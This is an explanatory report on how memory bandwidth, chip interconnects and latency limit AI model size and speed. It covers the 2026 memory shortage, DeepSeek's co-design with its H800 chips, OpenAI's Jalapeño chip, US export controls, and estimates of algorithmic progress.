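Slow memory limits capability by increasing the GPU time needed for each token. In the Llama example, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens cuts the server's output from 18,800 tokens per second to 585, so each token takes 32 times as much GPU time. With a fixed number of GPUs, the developer must shorten the model's reasoning, make fewer attempts at each problem, serve fewer people or choose a smaller model.

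Long context matters most for agents, which add the results of each action to their text and may work through hundreds of steps. If the cache no longer fits in memory, the system has to drop or summarize earlier material, or process it again. Nvidia, which sells hardware that relieves this problem, argues that limited context therefore means limited ability. The argument holds whenever an agent needs a detail that the system has dropped, but it is weaker when a good summary or a search through saved files would do.

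Reinforcement learning brings the limit into training. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The attempts come from decode, so slow decode leaves the model with fewer of them to learn from. Suppose developers train Llama 3.1 405B this way, start a new attempt whenever one ends, and reach 40 percent utilization in the training steps. For every eight B200s, the memory limits give roughly these rates:

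| Length of each attempt (tokens) | Tokens generated per second | Tokens trained on per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5,800 | 2,700 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Generation takes less than half as long as training for the shorter attempts, but it takes most of the total time for the longer ones, even at full memory bandwidth. With smaller caches, attempts would have to be longer before generation took more time than training, so the limit depends on the model's design as well as the chip.

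### The memory shortage of 2026

A memory shortage makes it harder to respond by buying more GPUs, since all of them need memory. SK Hynix, a leading HBM maker, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). It has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. The company profits from the impression of scarcity, but customers have signed those agreements. The International Energy Agency, cited by Patel and Singh, had earlier forecast that the HBM shortage would last at least until the end of 2027.

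Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369 percent from a year earlier, mostly because of rising prices, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The market researcher TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter and more slowly during 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce expects HBM4 to be priced at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, one Llama user's 52-gigabyte cache would take up memory worth $1,200 to $2,300 for as long as the conversation stayed active.

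TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by 50 percent in 2027. If both forecasts are right, their capital spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent that year.

The shortage makes Ma and Patterson's price comparison less useful for now, because ordinary memory has become expensive too. They expect the price gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to keep widening in the long term. They also hoped that HBF would ease the shortage, but flash is becoming more expensive as well. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that flash prices will rise 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter, faster than ordinary DRAM prices.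 The first HBF systems on the roadmap that Li and colleagues used are due in 2028, so HBF can't relieve the shortage before then.

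## Do the links between chips limit how large and fast models can be?

Developers can divide a large model among chips in several ways, and the choice determines how much data the chips have to exchange.

### Four ways to split a model

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, the text used for one update of the model's weights. Each copy calculates a gradient, which measures how changing each weight would affect the copy's errors. The copies then combine their gradients so that they all make the same update.

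Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices across chips. A chip with only part of a matrix may compute only part of each sum, so the chips have to combine their partial sums in every layer.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, and each passes its results to the next. This sends little data, but later chips have to wait for earlier ones. To reduce the waiting, developers split the batch into small pieces, called microbatches. In a simple schedule with p chips and m microbatches, each chip is idle for (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m) of the time. With 8 chips, that is 47 percent for 8 microbatches and 11 percent for 56. Better schedules can remove most of this idle time, but each chip still has to reread its weights for every microbatch, so very small microbatches waste memory bandwidth.

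Expert parallelism puts the sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and those chips then send the results onward.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic each method causes. The table applies them to a model with 121 billion weights, arranged in 100 layers of two 12,288-by-49,152 matrices each. The batch is 4 million tokens, and each method splits the work eight ways. The last row assumes a mixture-of-experts model of the same width and depth that sends each token to one expert per layer.

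| Method | What the chips exchange | Numbers exchanged per update (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for all the weights | 1.7 |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial sums in every layer | 138 |
| Pipeline parallelism | Results at the borders between stages | 0.7 |
| Expert parallelism | Each token's data, in nearly every layer | 8.5 |

Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips connected by very fast links, and use the other methods across slower links. The largest runs combine several methods because splitting the work in only one way causes more traffic.

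The best settings also depend on the machine. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) reports that larger microbatches usually helped on a cluster of AMD MI250 GPUs, because larger messages made better use of its limited bandwidth. On some other GPUs, larger microbatches slowed training by saturating the links, stalling the pipeline and overheating the chips.

### How large a training run can the links support?

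Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run could get if it had to finish within three months. With the time fixed, a larger run needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. As the pieces shrink, the amount of arithmetic in each one falls faster than the amount of data it has to move, so with enough chips, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

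Their model is a simplified transformer that leaves out the comparisons between tokens. It trains on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended in 2022. They assume that the batch grows slowly with the size of the run and that GPUs never fail, and they use a program to search for the best mix of the four methods. The table shows the run size at which GPU utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain.

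| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight, with ordinary network links between servers | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with all delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| All H100s linked at the speed used inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

The older A100 did slightly better than the H100, at 3 × 10²⁸ operations, because arithmetic speed had grown faster than link speed between the two generations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that the best links available in 2024 could support runs of about 10³⁰ operations before delay starts to reduce utilization. Such a run would have cost over a trillion dollars at that year's rental prices, so developers might run out of money before the links became the limit.

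### The latency wall

More cables can add bandwidth, but they don't make a single message arrive sooner. This sets a minimum time for training, however many chips the developer buys:

training time ≥ updates × consecutive multiplications per update × delay per multiplication

In the model, each layer has two matrix multiplications that must run one after the other. With 100 layers, the forward pass has 200 multiplications and the backward pass another 200. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds on an A100. They assume 9 microseconds per multiplication to allow for the network as well, so an update takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.

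Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens per update, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, the largest possible model has 440 trillion weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations, using the rule of thumb of 6 × weights × tokens.

A training run at that limit would waste most of the hardware's capacity. A schedule that keeps the chips busy makes each update take at least three times as long, so the model can have only a third as many weights and train on a third as many tokens. The largest efficient run is therefore one ninth the size, about 3 × 10³⁰ operations.

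These limits are very sensitive to the assumptions, because the size of the largest run is proportional to

(batch size × training time ÷ (layers × delay))²

A training run that lasts one year instead of three months could be 16 times as large. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by around 2029. Training on more tokens per weight lowers the limit. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 214 tokens per weight, and at that ratio the limit falls to about 2 × 10³⁰ operations.

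### Larger batches and shallower models

If the batch doubles and the model still learns as much from each token, it needs half as many updates. But a larger batch only makes the gradient more accurate, and this helps less and less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from a 2018 study of large batches:

progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the gradient varies from one sample of text to another. When the batch equals the noise scale, an update makes half the maximum progress. A batch ten times as large raises this to 91 percent, so the developer uses ten times the computation per update for 1.8 times the progress.

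Larger batches become useful as a model improves, because its remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of training computation, so 1,000 times the computation allows a batch about three times as large. Researchers at DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, so the same increase allows a batch about ten times as large. Using DeepSeek's estimate in the simulation raises the largest efficient run from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this estimate optimistic, partly because DeepSeek had trained many of its models on more tokens per weight than the Chinchilla ratio.

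Developers can also make models wider and shallower. Chips can share the work of a wide layer, but they have to process successive layers in order. Halving the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same would quadruple the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce quality. In the Chinchilla models, depth grew with roughly the fourth root of the number of weights.

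Some recent designs add consecutive steps instead. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's model as "lightly looped", which means it runs some of its layers more than once for each token. Looping gets more computation out of the same weights, but running 100 layers twice takes as long as running 200 layers once.

### How close are the largest runs of 2026?

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest published estimate of training computation, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's figures. The simulated limit for efficient training on H100s is about 21 times as high, and the latency wall is about 24,000 times as high. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach the efficiency limit in the second half of 2028 and the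 wall around the start of 2033. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the largest run may already be bigger than GPT-6 Astra's.

Data centres are approaching the first limit too. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the site could do roughly 1.4 × 10²⁸ in three months. Its utilization won't necessarily drop, because the limit applies to H100s in groups of eight. Newer systems link many more GPUs at high speed, though each GPU also does more arithmetic and therefore needs more data.

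### How links limit the speed of answers

Links already limit how fast a model can answer. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, work out the limit for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. In each layer, every token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 one-byte numbers and comes back as 7,000 two-byte numbers. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, this takes:

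(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

The system alternates between two sets of tokens, so one set can travel while the chips process the other. Each layer therefore takes at least 242 microseconds, and the model's 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. If each step produces one token, each user gets at most 67 tokens per second, no matter how fast the chips are. Links of 900 gigabytes per second, as in Nvidia's GB200 racks, cut each exchange to 6.7 microseconds and raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second.

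Zhao and colleagues call the higher figure purely theoretical. It leaves out the fixed delay of each message, which matters little when an exchange takes 121 microseconds but a great deal when it takes 6.7. If sending the tokens out and bringing them back each added 5 microseconds, the limit would fall from 1,200 to about 490 tokens per second. Because this delay matters more as links get faster, Ma and Patterson want researchers to work on network delay as well as memory. In long conversations, attention can also take longer than the exchanges.

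Delay matters much more on ordinary office networks. *MCCL* (2026), which describes software for training models on a fleet of Macs at Skywalker Sound, estimates the delay from splitting each layer of a language model between the Macs. Each layer would need two exchanges, each taking at least 0.59 milliseconds however little data it carried. A 32-layer model would spend 38 milliseconds per token on communication alone, which would limit it to about 26 tokens per second.

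### Why the size of a linked group affects the size of a model

Nvidia's racks connect 72 GPUs through switches, so each GPU can exchange data with any other in the rack at full speed. A model that fits in one of these groups can use all the group's chips at once for every token. The table assumes that half the group's memory holds weights, at one byte each, and the rest holds KV caches and other working data. The range for Rubin comes from Nvidia's two bandwidth figures, 19.2 and 22 terabytes per second per GPU.

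| Linked group | Total memory (TB) | Weights that fit in half (trillions) | Time to read those weights (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 | 0.32 | 12 |
| 8 B200s | 1.5 | 0.77 | 12 |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 20.7 | 10 | 6.5 to 7.5 |

A model with ten trillion weights would need about 32 H100 servers. If they formed a pipeline, each token would have to pass through the servers in order, with a wait of 12 milliseconds at each one while it read its weights. The user would get fewer than three tokens per second. On a single Rubin rack, all 72 GPUs read their parts at the same time, so the limit is about 130 to 150 tokens per second. (This applies to mixture-of-experts models too, because with many users nearly every expert is busy.)

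While one user waits, the pipeline of H100 servers can work on other users' tokens. The developer could also spread the experts over all the servers, as DeepSeek does, but the tokens would then have to travel over the slower links between servers. A larger linked group therefore makes a larger model practical at a speed people will accept, even with the same total number of chips.

Google's TPUs form much larger groups, called pods. By Google's figures, a pod of its Ironwood TPUs, introduced in 2025, has up to 9,216 chips and 1.77 petabytes of memory, about 85 times as much as a Rubin rack. Pods therefore suit very large models, but each chip connects directly only to its neighbours, so messages to distant chips pass through others on the way. Developers have to place the parts of a model so that chips mostly exchange data with others nearby.

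Exchanges between GPUs can slow down when traffic leaves a rack. *X-MoE* (2025) measured this on Frontier, an American supercomputer with up to 256 AMD GPUs per rack. The time for an exchange among all the GPUs stayed fairly steady from 32 to 256 GPUs, then rose sharply, probably because of congestion from other jobs between racks. The X-MoE team therefore spread its experts over no more than 256 GPUs.

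Better memory and links have also made newer chips more useful for running models than their arithmetic speed suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines chip sales with an Epoch AI index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

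### Does AI still need giant machines?

Glenn Lockwood, who worked on large training clusters at Microsoft and now works at the storage company VAST, thinks AI no longer needs such large clusters. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, points to a huge model, evidently GPT-4.5, that OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew within months. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, so Lockwood infers that it needed about 120 GPUs to answer a single request. OpenAI's first reasoning model, probably trained on a smaller and older machine, was much better received. Lockwood attributes the giant sites still under construction mostly to sunk cost, since companies planned them when larger models seemed to be the only way forward.

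The high price of GPT-4.5 may have been due as much to the hardware as to the model. If it needed 15 eight-GPU servers, most of its traffic had to travel between servers, over slower links than those inside each one. The same model would fit in two 72-GPU racks, where more of the traffic could stay on fast links. Very large models that were impractical in early 2025 can therefore be practical now.

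Companies also had other reasons to delay very large models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said developers want to be sure they have the right algorithms before paying for a very large training run. GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers have since returned to building larger models. It has the highest estimated training computation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed, so we can't tell whether size was the main reason for the model's success.

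Lockwood also reports, from data on a couple of dozen production runs, that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models in hours or days. For example, a run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs could take three days on 100,000. But shorter runs put more demand on the links, so a developer who wants results in days has more need of a large, tightly linked machine. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the size of the largest efficient run is proportional to the square of the training time. Cutting three months to three days lowers the limit for H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run.

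Reinforcement learning fits Lockwood's argument better. Separate groups of chips can generate attempts at problems without exchanging data. They only have to send back the text and the scores, and receive new weights from time to time. Sending a copy of Llama 3.1 405B's weights, at one byte each, takes about 8 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The chips that update the weights still need fast links, but those chips may be a minority when the attempts are long.

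Ordinary training can also use several sites. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 both trained across multiple clusters. Sites can save bandwidth by training separate copies of the model for many steps and occasionally exchanging compressed updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example that needs 13.1 megabytes per second, based on rough guesses about key values. That is about 4,000 times less than the 50-gigabyte-per-second links in DeepSeek's calculation. At that speed, sending all of Llama 3.1 405B's weights once, at two bytes each, would take 17 hours, so the method depends on the copies learning well with little communication.

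Smaller developers may not be able to count on this. *Thomson* (2026), an account of training language models on rented hardware, gives the number of connected machines available in one place as the main constraint. The team moved between cloud regions several times to find enough connected machines, because it did not consider capacity spread across regions a substitute.

Training across more sites doesn't remove the latency wall either, because each copy of the model still has to make its updates in order. Adding copies helps in much the same way as using a larger batch, with similar diminishing returns.

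## What has designing models and chips together achieved?

The Chinese company DeepSeek couldn't change the chips it used, so it adapted its model and software to their slow links. In 2024 it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export controls. The H800's links to other GPUs in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, instead of the H100's 900. OpenAI has since taken the opposite approach and designed a chip to suit language models.

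### How DeepSeek-V3 fits the H800

Zhao and colleagues, who built the system at DeepSeek, explain which hardware limit each design choice addresses.

| Design choice | Hardware limit | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory size and bandwidth | 70 KB of KV cache per token, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | 250 billion operations per training token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B |
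| FP8 training | Arithmetic and memory | One byte per number instead of two in most matrix multiplications |
| Restricted expert routing | Links between servers | At most four copies of a token sent between servers, instead of eight |
| Predicting two tokens per step | Slow decode | 1.8 times as many tokens per second |

DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all the attention heads into one short vector. Learned matrices then recover what each head needs. V3 caches 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, about 70 kilobytes in total, while Llama 3.1 405B caches 2,048 in each of its 126 layers. Compression therefore makes the cache about 3.6 times smaller per layer, and the rest of the sevenfold reduction comes from V3 having about half as many layers.

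V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token goes to one shared expert and eight of 256 others, which DeepSeek spread over eight servers. An H800 can send about 160 gigabytes per second to GPUs in its own server but only about 40 to other servers. The software therefore sends one copy of a token to each server that needs it, then passes it on over the fast links inside that server. DeepSeek also limited each token's eight experts to at most four servers. If the model picked experts at random, it would send each token to about 5.3 servers on average, so the limit typically cuts traffic between servers by about a quarter.

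FP8 training also needed a workaround, because the H800's matrix units keep only 13 fraction bits when they add FP8 products, so errors build up in long sums. DeepSeek moved partial sums to the ordinary arithmetic units, which add more precisely. These units also applied separate scales to small blocks of numbers, which the matrix units could not do. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, accuracy fell by less than 0.25 percent compared with BF16.

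DeepSeek devised a logarithmic number format for data that travels between chips, and in tests its 8-bit version trained models more accurately than FP8. But GPUs compute logarithms and exponentials slowly, so converting the numbers could add 50 to 100 percent overhead to an exchange. DeepSeek therefore left the format out, which is a small but well-documented case of the hardware lottery.

The finished system trained on 273 billion tokens a day. At the same arithmetic rate, the cluster could have trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 28 billion a day. Zhao and colleagues tested the techniques mainly on smaller models, because full-scale comparisons would have cost too much, so nobody knows how much each technique contributed to the final model's quality.

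### What DeepSeek asked chip makers to change

Zhao and colleagues also asked chip makers to remove the limits they had worked around. Their main requests were:

- matrix units that add FP8 products more precisely and apply the scales themselves
- a single network within and between servers, with its own processors (up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks were handling communication during training)
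- network cards that can spread one message over several parallel networks
- circuits that compress data before sending it
- DRAM stacked on top of the processor
- better detection of errors that corrupt results without stopping the program

Nvidia's Blackwell chips apply scaling factors inside their matrix units, and its ConnectX-8 network card supports four parallel networks. Zhao and colleagues already cite both products in their paper, so Nvidia did not add these features in response to it. Nvidia probably added them because many customers had the same problems.

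DeepSeek's requests changed with its next models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on a model with 1.6 trillion weights and a smaller version, describes a kernel that processes experts in small groups. While the chip computes one group, it sends and receives data for others. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap. With enough bandwidth, the exchanges take no extra time at all. If a token's data is h numbers long and an expert is d numbers wide, the expert does 6hd operations for each token, while the links carry 3h bytes. The links can keep up as long as:

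peak FLOP/s ÷ link bandwidth ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

By this formula, a B200 running at its full FP8 rate needs about 730 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, and the links in Nvidia's GB200 racks carry 900. DeepSeek therefore advises chip makers to aim for this balance rather than maximize bandwidth. The formula assumes that the matrix units are busy, so faster links can still help when a few users want very fast answers.

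DeepSeek also asked for higher power limits on chips, because a chip that computes, reads memory and communicates all at once can hit its limit and slow down. It suggested changing models too, by replacing a common function in the feed-forward layers with one that needs no exponentials or division.

### Which choices DeepSeek kept in 2026

DeepSeek-V4 dropped the limit on how many servers a token's experts can be on, which had addressed a weakness of one particular cluster. It kept mixture of experts and shrank the KV cache much further, choices that save arithmetic and memory on any chip. With a text of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10 percent as much cache and 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, which was already efficient.

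*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from September that needs 890 bytes of cache per token, plus a fixed-size store of recent tokens. The model merges neighbouring tokens into shared entries, uses the same entries in several layers, and stores them at four-bit precision. A 100,000-token conversation takes up 89 megabytes, compared with 7 gigabytes for V3 and 52 for Llama 3.1 405B. The B200 server in the earlier example, which had room for 14 of Llama's caches, could hold about 8,000 of these.

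Another 196 billion of the model's weights are in lookup tables. The input tokens alone determine which entries the model needs, so the system can fetch them early from the host computer's cheaper memory. This reduces the need for HBM without making the GPU wait.

DeepSeek also designed this model to run on many kinds of chips. It chose MXFP4 for one four-bit calculation because more chips support it, although other formats were more accurate. The cache uses a format close to NVFP4, but the software converts the numbers before multiplying them, so the chip doesn't need FP4 matrix units.

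### Chips from AI companies

Google has designed chips for its own models for more than a decade. Yazdanbakhsh says the first TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt on neural networks as other chips of its time. A new chip can't repeat that gain over today's GPUs, because GPUs now have matrix units too. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own AI chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking to build one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

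In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom for running language models. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) published the chip's specifications and first test results in August in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The table compares Jalapeño with Nvidia's Rubin, which has two compute dies in each package.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
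| Peak rate in FP4 (PFLOP/s) | 13.4 | 35 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 15.4 | 19.2 |
| Operations per byte to stay busy | 870 | 1,820 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | 1,800 to 2,300 |
| Bandwidth per watt (GB/s) | 22 | 8 to 11 |

Jalapeño trades arithmetic throughput for memory bandwidth, as the analysis of decode would suggest. Each group of cores also has its own nearby section of HBM, and a separate network coordinates the groups. This avoids many of the fixed delays that slow GPUs when they serve few users. Jalapeño ran DeepSeek-R1 at over 700 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding.

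Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public results for Rubin, even though the Rubin system did guess ahead. The two produced about the same number of tokens per dollar. OpenAI supplied all the Jalapeño figures, though Shan and colleagues watched test runs in its lab. The tests used about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and didn't include long agent conversations, which are harder to serve. The software for both chips was also at an early stage, so the ranking could change.

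Having both a model team and a chip team doesn't guarantee success. Shan and colleagues write that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes have yet to succeed, although both companies started work on chips much earlier than OpenAI did.

### US chip controls as a natural experiment

US export controls offer a rough test of how much hardware matters, because they left Chinese laboratories with worse chips than their American rivals had. DeepSeek had to do extra engineering and give up some computing capacity to work around the H800's slower links, but it still trained a leading model. The controls also limited the number of chips. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

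Chinese chips have been more useful for running models than for training them. According to 4o4-ai's summary of reporting by The Register, DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei chips but returned to Nvidia because of chip-quality problems, slow links and immature software. By the time of V4, DeepSeek had tested its expert kernel on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. TrendForce reports that several Chinese chip makers supported V4 on the day of its release, whereas support on chips other than Nvidia's had usually come months later. Laboratories can also keep using older Nvidia chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running the model on H20s, which have no FP4 matrix units.

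But Chinese laboratories have also used restricted chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China (reported in AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese companies obtained Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. The Chinese company Moonshot was reportedly seeking more of them for its next model (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). According to Baker McKenzie, the US government also changed its rules in January 2026 to consider exports of chips such as the H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

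Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, complicates the comparison further because it lets a laboratory benefit from computation that a competitor paid for. A Chinese model that nearly matches an American one therefore doesn't show that its developer could have reached that level with its own chips alone.

In November, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, announced a rule against using data centres in other countries to get around restrictions on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since November 19, advanced chips need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore,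 with an exception for qualifying US companies. Data centres have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Tencent has also delayed its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The rule is too new to have caused most of these delays.

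DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. It reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The gap can be wider on some skills. In the kernel-writing test described earlier, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 reached less than half of GPT-6-Astra's speed without hints.

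None of this evidence separates the effect of chip design from the effect of having fewer chips. Co-design seems to have made up for much of the H800's slow links, but Moonshot's forecast suggests that co-design can't easily make up for losing a large share of the chips.

### Can chip design keep up with the models?

Yazdanbakhsh points out that AI models change every few months, while traditional co-design assumes that the workload stays much the same for years. Jalapeño's design work began in mid-2024, and Shan and colleagues expect most of its production at the end of 2027, about three and a half years later. DeepSeek cut its KV cache per token 79-fold in the 21 months between V3 and V4.1-Flash, so a chip balanced for V3 could have the wrong mix of memory and arithmetic by the time it reached data centres.

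Older computers show how this can go wrong. According to Yazdanbakhsh, two supercomputer projects, the CDC 8600 and STAR, relied too heavily on units that process long lists of numbers. Real programs also needed a lot of ordinary arithmetic, and setting up the special units took much of the running time. Seymour Cray's later Cray-1 balanced the two kinds of work and succeeded.

OpenAI tried to avoid this mistake by keeping Jalapeño general. Its matrix units handle smaller matrices than a TPU's, so matrices of awkward sizes waste less of the chip. OpenAI also uses the same chips for prefill and decode, because the mix of the two keeps changing and separate chips could sit idle. The test with DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence that this worked. R1 uses latent attention, and OpenAI had no kernel for that until the test required one. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the kernel without help from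 the kernel engineers.

New models can run badly at first, even on established chips. SemiAnalysis found that one of Nvidia's software packages did not work well with DeepSeek-V4 at launch. AMD's software had similar problems, but its engineers greatly improved performance within a month. Software changes can therefore fix many mismatches between models and chips long before a new chip could, though they can't add memory bandwidth.

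AI is also starting to help design the chips. OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with the same project done without AI, so the time saved is unknown. It also credits AI with shrinking the matrix units by 10 percent and another group of arithmetic units by 8 percent.

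Faster design would shorten only part of the cycle. Halving Jalapeño's nine months would cut the three and a half years by about a tenth and leave the two years from tape-out to volume production unchanged. Nvidia got through this stage much faster with Rubin, which reached tape-out in October 2025 and began shipping in complete systems around August 2026. *内存瓶颈难破？* (赵, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division has shortened the testing of finished chips, which traditionally takes six to nine months, by expanding test capacity and manufacturing close to its data centres. Companies can also overlap generations, so new chips can arrive more often than every three years. OpenAI is well into developing its second chip and has begun planning a third. Each chip will still reflect decisions made long before anyone runs a model on it.

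## How much of past AI progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms?

A new chip takes years to reach data centres, while a better training method can spread in months. If most past progress came from better methods, slow improvement in chips would matter less. Researchers compare the gains from chips and methods by expressing both as amounts of computation.

### Compute-equivalent gain

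Suppose a developer needs 10²¹ operations to train a language model to a certain loss with an old method, but only 2.5 × 10²⁰ with a new one. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because it has the same effect as using four times the computation with the old method. This gain can differ between small and large training runs, which causes much of the disagreement about past progress.

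Three factors determine how much a developer gets out of training:

effective computation = dollars spent × operations per dollar × compute-equivalent gain

Effective computation is the product of three factors, which are spending, computation per dollar and better algorithms. Computation per dollar depends mainly on the price and speed of chips, and better algorithms usually include better data. For example, if a developer doubles its budget, buys chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar and adopts a method with a gain of 3, effective computation rises ninefold. Because the factors multiply, researchers compare their shares on a logarithmic scale. In this example, the budget accounts for 32 percent of the increase, the chips for 18 percent and the method for 50 percent. Separating the first two factors is useful because a bigger budget buys more hardware but doesn't require better hardware.

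### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the contribution of algorithms from published results. They collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, and started from the formula in DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Their main version leaves out E, which the data could not determine well. They assumed that each year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors, and found the factors that best fit the scores.

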